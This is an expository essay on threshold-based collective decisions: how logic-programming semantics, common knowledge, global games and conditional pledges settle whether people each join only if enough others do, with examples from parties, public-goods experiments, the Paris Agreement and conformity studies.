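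The argument that all five problems are hard therefore depends on the proof for the first. That proof starts from the earlier language, where deciding whether people can agree is NP-complete even without "not". It then turns each person's program into social rules by adding the condition that all the others do the same. As the example of Dad's brakes showed, this works only with the extra test, because without it the new rules can have an outcome even when the original programs allow no agreement.

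The proof needs the test, because without it the result may be false. If we drop the test but keep the paper's definition of a condition, in which a high count never makes a range false, and no program contains "not", then extra actions can never remove anyone's reason to act. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a smallest and a largest outcome, so the answer to the first problem is always "yes".

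As long as there are no nested conditions, the other four questions are easy too. We can find the smallest and largest outcomes step by step, as with at-least rules. We can then answer both sceptical questions from the smallest outcome, since whatever happens in every outcome happens in that one, and both credulous questions from the largest.

The problem becomes hard again if upper limits work properly, as they do in the translation. The condition [0, 0]{b} then means that nobody else does b, which expresses "not" without using the word. We can then use it to write the rules from the matching-pennies example, which have no consistent outcome.

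We can also use this condition to turn any program with "not" into social rules without it. We give one person, Ann, the program with every "not b" replaced by [0, 0]{b}, and we give a second person, Ben, rules to copy everything Ann does. Since Ben is the only other person, [0, 0]{b} is true exactly when Ann does not do b. Her new program therefore has the same fixed points as the original. Deciding whether a single program with "not" has a fixed point is NP-complete, as Buccafurri and Caminiti note, so the same problem for Ann and Ben is at least as hard. The paper's complexity results therefore hold for the outcomes that the translation produces, even though the published proof depends on a test that the translation omits.

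Nested conditions can also make the rules slow to apply if we follow the paper's definition literally. For example, a guest might have the condition [1, 3]{go}, with one inner condition for each instrument he wants to hear. Under that definition, the condition is met if some group of at most three people at the party can play all the instruments between them. With many instruments and a limit that can be larger than three, checking this is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, so applying the rules even once is not quick in general. With the corrected counts it is quick, because we only count the people at the party and the players of each instrument.

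### Reading other people's minds

The rules can refer to anything in another person's program, including things nobody could observe. Buccafurri and Caminiti explicitly assume perfect communication, so everyone knows everyone else's state of mind. For example, guest 1 knows before anyone arrives who is going, and guest 3 knows whether guest 2 intends to drive.

The paper's version of a well-known puzzle shows how much this assumption allows. A king puts a white or black spot on the forehead of each of two wise men, tells them that at least one spot is white, and repeatedly asks whether they know their own colour. A man who sees a black spot can answer "white" at once. If neither answers the first time, each can conclude that the other saw a white spot.

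The program stores each wise man's colour in his own list of facts, so that the other man's rules can refer to it. The language would also allow a rule in which a man looks up his own colour, and the puzzle works only because the programmers took care not to write one. Logics of knowledge, by contrast, represent what each person knows and does not know.

As future work, Buccafurri and Caminiti propose making everything in a program private unless its owner marks it as public. Sending a message would then mean making certain facts visible to one person or a group. They also mention a method by Satoh and Yamamoto for cases where communication fails or is slow. While waiting for a reply, a program assumes a default answer, and it revises its conclusions if the actual reply differs.

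Other researchers have based similar languages on different kinds of logic. *Social Default Theories* (Sakama, 2009) uses default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless something contradicts it. Each person has a separate theory that takes others' attitudes into account, and an outcome represents an agreement among their beliefs. Sakama applies this to negotiation and planning by several people.

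Buccafurri (2008) presented a new version of the social language, developed with Caminiti and Laurendi, that defines outcomes as stable models from the start. Its outcomes can include conclusions that people reach together but none could have reached alone.

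## Can two people each go only because the other goes?

Anna and Ben are each invited to a party, and each will go if the other does. It is consistent for both to stay home, and also for both to go. The second outcome is self-supporting, because each is the other's only reason for going. Logicians have argued for more than thirty years about whether rules like these allow such an outcome.

### The party-invitation problem

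The puzzle comes from database research. In *Monotonic Aggregation in Deductive Databases*, a conference paper of 1992 that appeared in a journal in 1997, Ross and Sagiv imagine a host whose guests refuse to come unless they are sure of knowing at least k other people there. Each guest tells the host his own k, and the host has a list of who knows whom. If we combine the two rules of their program into one, it looks like this:

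coming(X) ← requires(X, K), K ≤ #count{Y : knows(X, Y), coming(Y)}

The rule is circular because it defines who is coming by counting who is coming. Some earlier methods avoided this by determining whether each person in a count was coming before using the count. That works only if the acquaintances never form a loop, and any two guests who know each other already form one.

Ross and Sagiv instead take the smallest consistent outcome, which leaves Anna and Ben at home. They explicitly assume that each guest needs proof that others are committed, and they "do not allow groups of friends to decide collectively to attend".

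The problem has since become a test case for logic software. *An Unfolding-Based Semantics for Logic Programming with Aggregates*, for example, uses it as a benchmark with varying numbers of guests.

### Least, stable and supported models

A model of a set of rules is any outcome that breaks none of them, so in a model, everyone whose condition holds goes. Anna and Ben's rules have two models, one in which neither goes and one in which both go. If Anna went alone, Ben's condition would hold but he would stay home, which breaks his rule.

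A model can include people who have no reason to go. In a supported model, everyone who goes has a rule whose condition holds, so a supported model is the same as a consistent outcome. The least model, if there is one, is the model that every other model contains.

Anna and Ben's rules contain no "not", so we can test whether an outcome is a stable model just by starting with nobody going and applying the rules to see if they produce it. Neither rule applies when nobody is going, so the outcome in which both go fails the test.

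The result changes if we treat a count the way the test treats "not" and decide whether the condition holds before we start rebuilding. David Kemp and Peter Stuckey did this in 1991, in the first attempt to define stable models for rules with counts. If both guests go, each has one other person going, so both conditions hold. We delete the conditions, which leaves two rules that always apply. The rebuilt outcome contains both guests, so it passes the test.

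Alviano, Faber and Gebser (2021) illustrate the problem in *Aggregate Semantics for Propositional Answer Set Programs* with a single rule, which says that *a* holds if the number of true items in a list containing only *a* is above zero. This should mean only "*a* if *a*", yet Kemp and Stuckey's test accepts *a* as true.

Kemp and Stuckey also proposed a version with a third truth value, "undefined", in which a count has no value until everyone in it is settled as either going or not going. Ross and Sagiv object that this leaves too much undefined whenever the guests' acquaintances form a loop.

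| Reading | Anna and Ben |
|---|---|
| Least model | Neither goes |
| Stable model, with counts rebuilt from nobody | Neither goes |
| Stable model, with counts fixed in advance (Kemp and Stuckey) | Neither or both |
| Supported model | Neither or both |
| Three truth values (Kemp and Stuckey) | Undefined |

### Could they not just talk?

In *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates*, Pelov, Denecker and Bruynooghe defend the outcome in which both go. They concede that most logicians consider supported models a weak way to give rules a meaning, but think they are the right way here. They argue that both going is a correct solution, though not the smallest, because in reality the two friends may discuss their decisions with each other.

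The argument for requiring a grounded outcome is that a conclusion should not be its own reason. Company control, another standard example, shows what can go wrong without this requirement. One company controls another if it and the companies it controls together own more than half of the other's shares. Suppose Alpha owns 30 percent of Beta and 30 percent of Gamma, and Beta and Gamma own 30 percent of each other. If Alpha controlled Beta, their combined 60 percent of Gamma would give Alpha control of Gamma. If it controlled Gamma, it would control Beta in the same way. The claim that Alpha controls both is therefore consistent, although Alpha's own shares do not give it a majority in either.

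The rule about control defines a fact, so any claim of control that the definition cannot establish is false, and no conversation would give Alpha more shares. The rules about the party describe what Anna and Ben are willing to do, so they can go together if they arrange it by phone.

The two papers also make different assumptions about the guests. Pelov and colleagues take the problem from Ross and Sagiv but leave out the assumption that friends cannot decide together. Anna and Ben stay home under that assumption but may go without it, so the papers reach different results without a logical error in either.

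### Tom and the logic seminar

A single person can run into a similar problem if he counts himself toward his own threshold. Liu and Stoller (2020), in *Recursive Rules with Aggregation*, give the example of Tom, who will attend a logic seminar if at least 20 people attend. If 20 others attend, Tom will too, and if only ten do, he won't. But if exactly 19 others attend, Tom keeps to his rule whether he goes, making 20, or stays away.

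Liu and Stoller show that "no", "undefined" and "two possible outcomes" are all correct answers under different assumptions, and they ask the programmer to declare which assumptions apply.

If attendance is *certain*, people attend only if the facts and rules prove that they do. We can prove that 19 people will attend, but the rule requires 20, so Tom does not attend.

If attendance is *uncertain*, the lack of a proof that Tom will attend does not mean that he will stay away. The programmer can add that the rules are *complete*, meaning that they give every reason anyone has for attending, so Tom stays away if fewer than 20 people attend. With ten others attending, this rules out his coming for some other reason, so he stays away. With 19 others, his attendance is still undefined, because the total is 19 or 20 depending on whether he comes.

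If we want definite outcomes, we can try the case where Tom goes and the case where he doesn't. Both fit the rules, so there are two possible outcomes. Calling the result "undefined" therefore expresses the same assumption as saying there are two possible outcomes.

Finally, the programmer can declare attendance *closed*, so that a statement is false if we could prove it only by first assuming it. We would have to count Tom as attending to prove that he attends, so the answer is "no" again.

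These declarations also explain the dispute about Anna and Ben. According to Liu and Stoller, complete rules that are not closed give the supported models, and closing them gives the stable models.

Tom's puzzle disappears if he counts only the others, because he then has to say whether he needs 19 of them or 20. If he needs 19 he goes, and if he needs 20 he stays away. But suppose Tom and his colleague Una each need 20 others, and 19 people besides them will attend. Tom would have 19 others without Una and 20 with her, and she is in the same position. Each therefore goes only if the other does, as with Anna and Ben. Under the closed reading neither goes, and under the complete reading either both go or neither does.

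### Counts that can undo their own result

At-least rules are monotone, meaning that an extra participant never discourages anyone from going. Pelov and colleagues prove that if every rule is monotone, the least model is the only stable model under their most precise definition.

A rule that requires an exact number is harder to handle. The usual example is "p(a) if exactly one thing is p". Suppose p means "is a member of the club" and a is Ada. Then Ada is a member if the club has exactly one member. If nobody else has a rule for joining, the rule has two supported models, an empty club and a club with only Ada in it.

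Kemp and Stuckey accepted both outcomes, as did Michael Gelfond in 2002. Most later definitions, including one by Gelfond and Yuanlin Zhang, accept only the empty club, because Ada would be a member only because she is a member. Under Liu and Stoller's default settings, both outcomes are possible for Ada, but Tom stays away. This is because they treat at-least rules as certain by default, whereas a rule that depends on an exact count of its own results must be uncertain.

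The difference between requiring *at least* one member and *exactly* one matters when someone else joins for reasons of her own. Suppose Bea is a member whatever happens. If Ada's rule requires at least one member, she joins and her reason still holds. If it requires exactly one, Bea's membership gives Ada a reason to join, but joining makes two members and removes that reason, so neither joining nor staying out is consistent with her rule.

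Exact counts can also allow several outcomes with no smallest one. Ross and Sagiv give a small program that we can restate as a story about two meals. Bea will be at both lunch and dinner. Al goes to lunch if exactly one person goes to dinner, and he goes to dinner if exactly one person goes to lunch. He must go to one meal and skip the other, but the rules do not determine which. Neither outcome is self-supporting, since Al goes to one meal because only Bea is at the other. If he needed at least one person instead, he would go to both.

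At-most rules cause the same ambiguity. If Anna and Ben each went only when nobody else did, either could go alone. Both outcomes are stable models, so banning self-support does not help us choose between them.

### Guests who come regardless

*Fixpoint Semantics and Optimization of Recursive Datalog Programs with Aggregates* (2017) describes a version of the party in Datalog, a database language based on logical rules. The organiser always attends, and other people join once at least three of their friends have joined. The number of a guest's friends who have joined never falls, so once it reaches three the guest can commit for good.

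Suppose there are three organisers. Marta is friends with all three, so she joins. Leo is friends with two of the organisers and with Marta, so he joins next. This outcome is grounded, and it would still be grounded if Marta counted Leo among her friends, because she had three friends there before he joined. A loop of friendships matters only when the people in it cannot reach their thresholds without one another.

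But having an organiser does not always ground every guest's attendance. With only one organiser, nobody else could join, since everyone else needs three friends to go. Even with three organisers, four students whose only friends are one another would each wait for the other three. Under the grounded reading all four stay home, while under the supported reading either all four go or none do.

In Anna and Ben's case, one organiser is enough. If Anna is giving the party, her attendance meets Ben's threshold of one other person, so both go under every reading in the table above.

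### What current software does

Alviano and colleagues compare five ways of defining stable models for rules with counts, sums and similar expressions. If a program contains only at-least counts, four of the five always give the same result, the least model. With a window [l, h], the condition can become true and then false again as people join. Three of those four definitions still agree on windows, but the fourth can accept extra outcomes.

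An example shows why someone might want those extra outcomes. Suppose Anna has two rules, to go if Ben goes and to go if he stays home, while Ben goes if Anna does. Intuitively, both go, since Anna goes whatever Ben does. But most definitions give no outcome. When both go, only Anna's first rule applies, so each goes only because the other does.

The exception is the "ultimate" definition by Pelov and colleagues, under which Anna goes because she would go whether or not Ben does. This definition requires more computation, and they know of no practical program that needs this kind of reasoning by cases.

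The fifth definition is stricter than the others, even for at-least counts. Gelfond and Zhang proposed it in *Vicious Circle Principle and Logic Programs with Aggregates* (2014). It lets us use a count as a reason only after we have separately established everyone who will be in it. They also wanted equivalent wordings of a rule to give the same results. In some other systems, "if the count is at least 0" and "if the count is y, and y is at least 0" give different results.

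This strictness can leave threshold rules without an outcome. At the picnic with thresholds 0, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, the friend with threshold 0 goes regardless, which should be enough for the two friends with threshold 1. But each of those two also counts the other, so neither count can be used until the other friend's attendance is established. They cannot stay home either, because their thresholds are met. The picnic therefore has no outcome, and neither does Granovetter's riot, for the same reason. Alviano and colleagues call the ban on all such loops "a very strong condition", since a threshold can be met without everyone in the count. Liu and Stoller point out that the ban rejects even simple monotone programs that every other approach they know of accepts.

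Clingo and DLV, two widely used programs for finding stable models, use definitions under which Anna and Ben both stay home. A programmer who also wants the outcome where both go has to add rules that guess who goes, as Buccafurri and Caminiti's translation does.

The two programs still differ in how they handle negation combined with counts that depend on their own results. Fandinno and Hansen (2025), in *Recursive Aggregates as Intensional Functions in Answer Set Programming*, express both definitions in one logical framework, which makes it possible to check whether two sets of rules will always behave alike. ASP-Core-2, the common language standard for such software, does not allow these counts. Fandinno and Hansen warn that adding rules can create a loop where there was none. For example, Anna's rule has no loop until Ben's is added.

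### Which answer fits which situation?

If guests arrive one after another and each counts only the people already there, no loop can form. For example, if Anna and Ben each wait outside until the other has gone in, neither goes in. Alviano and colleagues note that the five definitions all agree when there are no loops, and the supported reading then agrees with them too.

If they decide at the same moment without talking, each has to guess what the other will do. The supported models are then the two outcomes that neither would regret, but they are not a forecast. Anna may guess wrong and go alone, which no reading in the table allows. The least model is a good prediction only if both stay home unless they are sure of company.

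If the two people can talk beforehand and trust what they hear, the supported reading fits best. It allows both to go or both to stay home, and they can choose to go if they would both enjoy the party. Talking only to the host does not help if each still waits for proof that the other is coming, unless the host accepts conditional pledges.

The grounded reading also assumes that nobody is going at the start. If Anna and Ben have gone to the same weekly party for years, each sees the other still going, and they may continue even though neither would start again alone. Ross and Sagiv make a comparable assumption about electronic circuits. If the only input of an AND gate is its own output, both 0 and 1 are consistent. They choose 0 and remark that a different default value would make the circuit settle at 1.

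Many guest lists mix these situations, because couples decide together while strangers wait to see who is coming. Suppose Anna and Ben are a couple, and Carla will come if at least two others do. Liu and Stoller allow a separate declaration for each predicate, so the programmer can leave the couple's joint decision open and declare Carla's closed. Then either all three go or nobody does, and Carla's own attendance never counts as a reason for her to go.

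## What must people know about one another, and can pledges replace that knowledge?

Guests who arrive one at a time can count the people already at the party. If everyone decides at once, each guest has to predict the count while the others try to predict what he will do. Even if enough people are willing to go, they may all stay home because they don't know they can rely on one another.

### The square and the kite

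In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1999) studies people who know only the thresholds of those they talk to, and who take part only if they are certain that enough others will. He counts each person toward their own threshold, so his threshold of three is k = 2 here.

Suppose Ida, Jon, Kim and Lev will each go only if at least two of the others go. In the first network, a square, Ida talks to Jon, Jon to Kim, Kim to Lev, and Lev to Ida. In the second, a kite, Ida, Jon and Kim all talk to one another, and Lev talks only to Kim. Both networks have four links.

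In the square, Ida knows that she, Jon and Lev would each go if at least two others went, so the three of them would be enough. But she can't be sure that Jon will go, because she knows nothing about Kim, who might refuse to go at all. If so, Jon would know, because he talks to Kim. He knows nothing about Lev, so he could count on Ida at most and would stay home. Ida can't count on Lev either, for the same reason, so she stays home. The other three are in the same position, so nobody goes.

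In the kite, Ida, Jon and Kim know one another's thresholds, and each knows that the other two know them too. They can therefore go together. Lev knows only Kim's threshold, so he stays home.

Lev would have gone if he had known about the others, since three people are going and he needs only two. With full information, the only consistent outcomes are that nobody goes or that all four do, so three people go without Lev only because of what he doesn't know. If people pass on what they hear, everyone in either network knows all four thresholds after a second round, and all four can go.

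A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. In the square, everyone knows that at least three people are willing to go, but nobody knows that anyone else knows it. In the kite, that fact is common knowledge among Ida, Jon and Kim.

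One well-informed person can't make up for the ignorance of the others. Suppose three people will each go if at least one other goes. The third knows everyone's threshold, but the first two know only their own. All three stay home, even though the third knows that everybody is willing. If the first two learn each other's thresholds, they go without needing to know anything about the third, who then goes too. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, shows that a communication network helps only in these two ways, by informing later participants about earlier ones and by creating common knowledge among people who join at the same stage.

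Conversation can also let the riot spread in Granovetter's second crowd, where it otherwise stops at the instigator because nobody has threshold 1. If the two people with threshold 2 know about him and about each other, they can join together, because each then has two others taking part. The person with threshold 3 joins next, and the others follow until all hundred are rioting. Chwe concludes that models without two-way communication make collective action look more fragile than it is.

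Two close friends of the same person usually know each other, as in the kite, so a circle of close friends easily forms common knowledge, but news leaves the circle slowly. Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, compares two networks of thirty people, one of close friends and one of acquaintances, in which each person hears from three others. After four rounds, a person has heard news from almost everyone in the acquaintance network but from only about a third of the close-friend network. In his 1999 simulations, close friendships worked better when thresholds were low and a small circle was enough to start, while acquaintances worked better when thresholds were high.

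### Is common knowledge too much to ask?

Few people can follow more than two or three layers of "she knows that he knows". Chwe mentions an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two people have 99 layers of such knowledge and still fail to coordinate because they lack the hundredth.

One answer is to weaken the definition, so that each person need only be 90 percent sure of the fact, 90 percent sure that the others are 90 percent sure, and so on. Another is that people recognise situations that produce common knowledge without working through the layers. When two people make eye contact, both know it, and the other layers follow.

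People can also misjudge what others can see. At a Xerox research laboratory that linked its offices by video, a psychologist and her colleague were both changing for jujitsu. He hung his jacket over his camera, and since she could no longer see him, she assumed that he couldn't see her. That would have been true in an ordinary room, but the jacket didn't block the view from her own camera.

Public events create common knowledge because the people watching can see that others are watching too. A warden at Stateville prison in Illinois pointed out that the guard in the central tower could see every prisoner, but the prisoners could also see when his back was turned. The warden therefore also posted guards elsewhere in the building.

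But common knowledge only makes it possible for Ida, Jon and Kim to go. All three could also consistently stay home, because each goes only if enough of the others do. Chwe gets his result by assuming that people reach the outcome with the most participation.

### Knowledge and prediction in logic

Dynamic epistemic logic describes how an event changes the facts and what people know about them. Baltag, Christoff and colleagues use it in *Dynamic Epistemic Logics of Diffusion and Prediction in Social Networks* to write threshold rules for people who watch their neighbours and never leave once they have joined.

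Let J(a) mean that person a has joined, and E(a) that enough of a's neighbours have joined to meet the threshold. K(a) before a statement means that a knows it, and [adopt] before a statement means that it will be true after the next round. They consider three rules, given here in this simplified notation.

| Rule | Formula | When a joins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | [adopt]J(a) ↔ J(a) or E(a) | Enough neighbours have joined |
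| Informed | [adopt]J(a) ↔ J(a) or K(a)E(a) | a knows that enough have joined |
| Predictive | [adopt]J(a) ↔ J(a) or K(a)[adopt]E(a) | a knows that enough will have joined after the next round |

Under the informed rule, a person must know that enough neighbours have joined, say at least half, but need not know which ones. The plain and informed rules give the same result if people always know what their neighbours are doing. Otherwise, uncertainty can slow or stop a cascade.

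The predictive rule can speed up a cascade. Suppose five people stand in a line, the first has joined, and each of the others joins if at least half of their neighbours do. Under the informed rule, one more person joins each round, so the cascade takes four rounds. Now suppose everyone can see two places in each direction and uses the predictive rule. The third person sees that the first has joined, predicts that the second will, and joins in the same round. The fourth can't see the first, so she waits. In the next round, she sees that the third has joined, so she joins too. The fifth also sees that the third has joined, predicts that the fourth will join, and joins in the same round as her. The cascade takes two rounds. Baltag and colleagues give an example with the same reduction in rounds.

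Baltag and colleagues give a complete proof system for the plain and informed rules, meaning that every statement true in all their models has a proof. They do this by rewriting each statement about the future as one about the present. This doesn't work for the predictive rule, because its formula has [adopt] on both sides, so whether a person joins depends on whether others join in the same round. They resolve this circularity by taking the smallest solution, and leave a complete proof system for the predictive rule to future work.

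The smallest solution is the grounded outcome. If nobody has joined yet and everyone needs at least one other person to join, nobody ever joins, however much they know, so Ida, Jon and Kim would all stay home. This model therefore differs from Chwe's in the same way as it did for Anna and Ben, and more knowledge can't remove the difference.

Baltag and colleagues also describe trendsetters, who join if they know that enough neighbours would follow. If Anna is a trendsetter, she goes first and Ben follows. But a single trendsetter isn't enough for the three in the kite, because each of the other two would still see only one person going.

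*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes this kind of logic as philosophically careful but almost never fitted to measurements of how things spread.

### When nobody can be sure

Most people will go to a party without being certain that enough others will go. Suppose a guest loses c by going and gains b if at least k of the n − 1 others go. He should go if b times the probability that at least k others go exceeds c. To use this rule, he needs to know that probability.

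Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived it in 1993 using what they called global games, in which each person has a slightly inaccurate estimate of what the choices are worth. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with two investors, but it works the same way for Anna and Ben.

Suppose each of them gains 10 from the party if the other comes and nothing otherwise, and loses c by making the trip. If c is above 10, neither goes. If c is below 0, because they enjoy the trip itself, both go. If they both know that c is between 0 and 10, either both go or neither does.

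Now suppose Anna and Ben each have only an estimate of c, with a small error. If Anna's estimate is just below 10, there is roughly an even chance that Ben's is above 10, in which case he will stay home. She can then expect to gain about 5 at most from going, at a cost of nearly 10, so she stays home too. Since both can work this out, neither goes at estimates just below 10, and the same argument then rules out going at slightly lower estimates. This continues down to 5, where the expected gain from an even chance that the other person goes equals the cost of going.

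We can also start from low estimates. If Anna's estimate is just above 0, there is roughly an even chance that Ben's is below 0, in which case he goes whatever she does. Going is therefore worth about 5 to her, and she expects to give up almost nothing, so she goes. The same argument then applies to slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 5. Each of them therefore goes if their own estimate is below 5 and stays home if it is above.

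The result holds however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero. If both estimates are close to 3, Anna and Ben both know that the trip is a nuisance and that they would enjoy the party together. But this is not common knowledge, and a long enough chain of "she may think that he may think" leads to a cost at which one of them would go whatever the other does.

With n guests, the even chance becomes an equal chance for every possible number of other participants. Take a guest whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, so that the others go if their estimates are lower than his. If he had no idea of the cost beforehand, his estimate is equally likely to be the lowest of the n, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The number of others who go is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to n − 1. Of these n possibilities, n − k are large enough, so he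 should go when

b(n − k)/n > c.

With ten guests and a threshold of 4, six of the ten possible numbers of other guests who go (4 to 9) are large enough, so the probability of success is 0.6. If b is 10, a guest goes when the cost is below 6. For any even n, guest 1's threshold of n/2 − 1 gives a probability of 1/2 + 1/n, which is 0.75 for four guests and 0.51 for a hundred.

A guest actually believes these chances are equal only if his estimate is at the cutoff. If his estimate is far below it and the errors are small, he can be almost sure that everyone will come. But treating every number as equally likely still gives him the right decision, so Morris and Shin recommend it as a shortcut that spares people from reasoning about what others think.

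The shortcut assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that neither more participants nor a lower cost ever makes going less attractive. It also assumes that at some costs people would go whatever the others did, and that at others they would never go. Finally, people's own estimates must be precise compared with what everybody knew beforehand.

The predicted outcome can be bad for everyone. In the example with ten guests, all of them stay home if the cost is 8, though each would gain 2 if they all went.

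Public information is a problem for the theory. If the host announces the cost to everyone, the guests may rely on the announcement more than on their own estimates, and then a full party and an empty one can both be consistent again. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among recent criticisms. Market prices are public and reflect what traders privately know, so in many economic applications, public information that makes several outcomes possible again arises without any announcement. Morris and Shin also raise the concern that we may not know what the inaccurate private estimates correspond to in real life.

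People's choices also depend on whether they know how reliable their information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) shows that information of low but known quality pushes people towards the choice that is best when every possible turnout is equally likely. Information of uncertain quality pushes them towards the choice with a guaranteed payoff, which for a party guest means staying home.

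### How a pledge replaces a prediction

Guests could tell one another what they plan to do. Morris and Shin consider this for the two investors. If neither benefits from the other's investment unless he invests too, they can report their estimates honestly and invest whenever both would profit. But if each benefits from the other's investment even without investing himself, he has a reason to encourage it when he plans to keep his own money. They can then no longer rely on honest reports to give the best result.

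A binding conditional pledge avoids this problem. Each person chooses a number k and signs a promise to go if at least k others are also bound to go. The organiser releases signers whose conditions fail, and repeats this until the conditions of all remaining signers are met. This leaves the largest group for which that is possible, and its members must go.

At the picnic for six friends, only three go if they wait for one another, but all six go if they sign pledges. Pledges also let Ida, Jon, Kim and Lev go together, even in the square, because only the organiser needs to know their thresholds.

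A signer never has to go without enough company. If the pledge succeeds, he gains b − c, and if it fails, he stays home and loses nothing. A guest with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 8 would not go if the chance of enough company were only 60 percent, but he can safely sign without estimating that chance. He does have to trust the organiser to count correctly and to hold the others to their word.

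The procedure works because the signers never object to extra participants. If Anna and Ben each pledged to go only if the other did not, the organiser would have to choose between them.

### Refunds and conditional contributions

At a party, people who stay home miss the fun. A public good, such as a playground, benefits people whether they have paid for it or not. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed such projects in 1984. Suppose a playground needs w contributors, each contribution costs c, and every neighbour gains b if it gets built. One person's contribution makes a difference only if exactly w − 1 others contribute. If the organisers keep the money when the project fails, contributing pays when

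b × P(exactly w − 1 others contribute) > c.

If they refund it, a contributor pays only when the project succeeds, so the condition becomes

b × P(exactly w − 1 others contribute) > c × P(at least w − 1 others contribute).

A refund protects contributors from paying for nothing, but they may still be tempted to let others pay. If there are ten neighbours, the playground needs five contributions, b is 10 and c is 4, then a neighbour who thinks every number of other contributors is equally likely sees her expected cost fall from 4 to 2.4 with a refund. But her contribution determines whether the playground is built only one time in ten, so her expected gain is 1, and she still does better to keep her money.

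In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied a version in which people may give any amount and get it back if the total falls short of the cost. They showed that if people know what the project is worth to one another, then, leaving aside certain implausible equilibria, contributions exactly cover the cost whenever the project is worth building.

Conditional pledges can also help when there is no fixed target and every contribution adds something. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each person can offer to contribute if at least a chosen number of people contribute in total. In the 195-person experiment in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), the number excludes the person making the offer, as k does here.

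The participants played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone received 10 points and either kept them or invested them in a project. Each investment gave 6 points to every member, including the investor. Investing therefore left a person 4 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others did, but if all five invested, each ended up with 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody invested.

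In some groups, members could only choose whether to invest. In others, each member entered how many others had to invest before they would, from 0 ("invest in any case") to 5 ("never invest"), and a computer found the largest set of members whose conditions were all met. If three people entered 2, one entered 4 and one entered 5, the first three invested.

| Average share investing, last ten rounds | Free choice | Conditional offers |
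|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Each person has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and knows only their own case | 53% | 81% |

The second row counts only the people who benefited. Investment fell over time in the groups with a free choice, but not in those with conditional offers. When everyone benefited, at least four of the five people invested in each of the last four rounds. When some might not benefit, cooperation in several groups collapsed near the end, partly because people tried to keep their points and the others' conditions were then no longer met.

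Reischmann's theory assumes that people avoid offers that could leave them worse off than they are now. It correctly predicted the outcomes groups settled on, but only about half of the individual offers were consistent with it.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* extends the method to offers of different sizes, such as "I will give x if the total reaches y". When people knew one another's situation, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, meaning nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse.

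### Treaties with a minimum number of parties

A treaty can protect its first members in the same way, by binding nobody until enough countries have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties had joined, together producing at least an estimated 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, thirty days after meeting both conditions.

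The first condition counts every country equally, while the second gives large emitters more weight. Neither fifty-five small countries nor a handful of large ones could have brought the agreement into force. Each country counts towards the total itself, so the first condition corresponds to a threshold of 54 others. Every country faces the same threshold, whereas people in Reischmann's experiment chose their own.

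The participation threshold determines only when a treaty enters into force. Under the general law of treaties, unless the treaty says otherwise, it does not end merely because membership later falls below that threshold. When the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020, the other parties remained bound. The agreement's threshold also guaranteed only participation, not a particular level of emissions cuts, because each country sets its own target.

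### Free riders and the choice of k

In Reischmann's experiment, a group could settle on four people investing and one keeping his points. If each of the four requires three others to invest and the fifth never invests, the investors get 24 points each and the fifth gets 34. He would get only 30 if he joined, so he has no reason to. The investors have no reason to withdraw either, because if one does, the other three's conditions are no longer met and everyone gets 10.

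An outcome with only three investors is less stable. The other two get 28 points each, but they would get 30 if all five invested. Each can safely offer to invest if the other four do, and if both make that offer, all five invest. Conditional offers therefore limit free riding in this game to at most one person, but they don't eliminate it.

A fixed target can eliminate free riding only if it requires everybody to take part, and then one refusal stops the project. Suppose the organisers of Reischmann's game had set a single target, with each person having a 20 percent chance of not benefiting.

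| Investors required | Chance that enough people benefit | Points for each investor if exactly that many invest | Points for someone who benefits but keeps his points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 74% | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 33% | 30 | None can do so |

A target of three can almost always be met, but it lets two people free ride. A target of five lets nobody free ride, but two-thirds of the time at least one person has no reason to invest. Organisers who don't know how many people are willing to contribute can easily set the target too high, and Reischmann notes that contributions that would have paid for something may then produce nothing.

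Letting people choose their own k avoids imposing a common target, but they may ask for more than they need. The four investors could each demand four others instead of three, to force the fifth person to join. If he gives in, they each get 30 points instead of 24, but if he refuses, all five get 10.

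## Do people behave as if they had thresholds?

Experimenters have tested whether people follow at-least rules by staging crowds of different sizes, by planting committed minorities in groups of paid volunteers, and by telling people how many others plan to join a protest. People clearly respond to the number of others, but showing that any one person has a threshold is harder because many studies observe each person at only one group size.

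### A jump in the laboratory, a slope in the street

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after confederates posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. In 1969, Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz had confederates stare upward on a New York street and recorded whether passers-by looked up. The researchers varied the number of confederates in both experiments.

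MacCoun (2012), in *The Burden of Social Proof*, fitted the same type of curve to both sets of results, and to a 1968 laboratory experiment by Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley:

y = m / (1 + e^(−c(s − b))).

Here y is the share of people who go along with the confederates, and s is the confederates' share of everyone present, so a person facing three confederates has s = 3/4. The curve is steepest at b, which acts as the threshold, and it cannot rise above m. The value of c determines how steep it is. A small c gives a gentle slope, and a very large one gives a sudden step. MacCoun's estimates for the three experiments produce these shares:

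| Confederates | Asch | Gerard and co-authors | Milgram and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12% | 36% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 32% | 27% | 68% |
| 5 | 32% | 30% | 77% |

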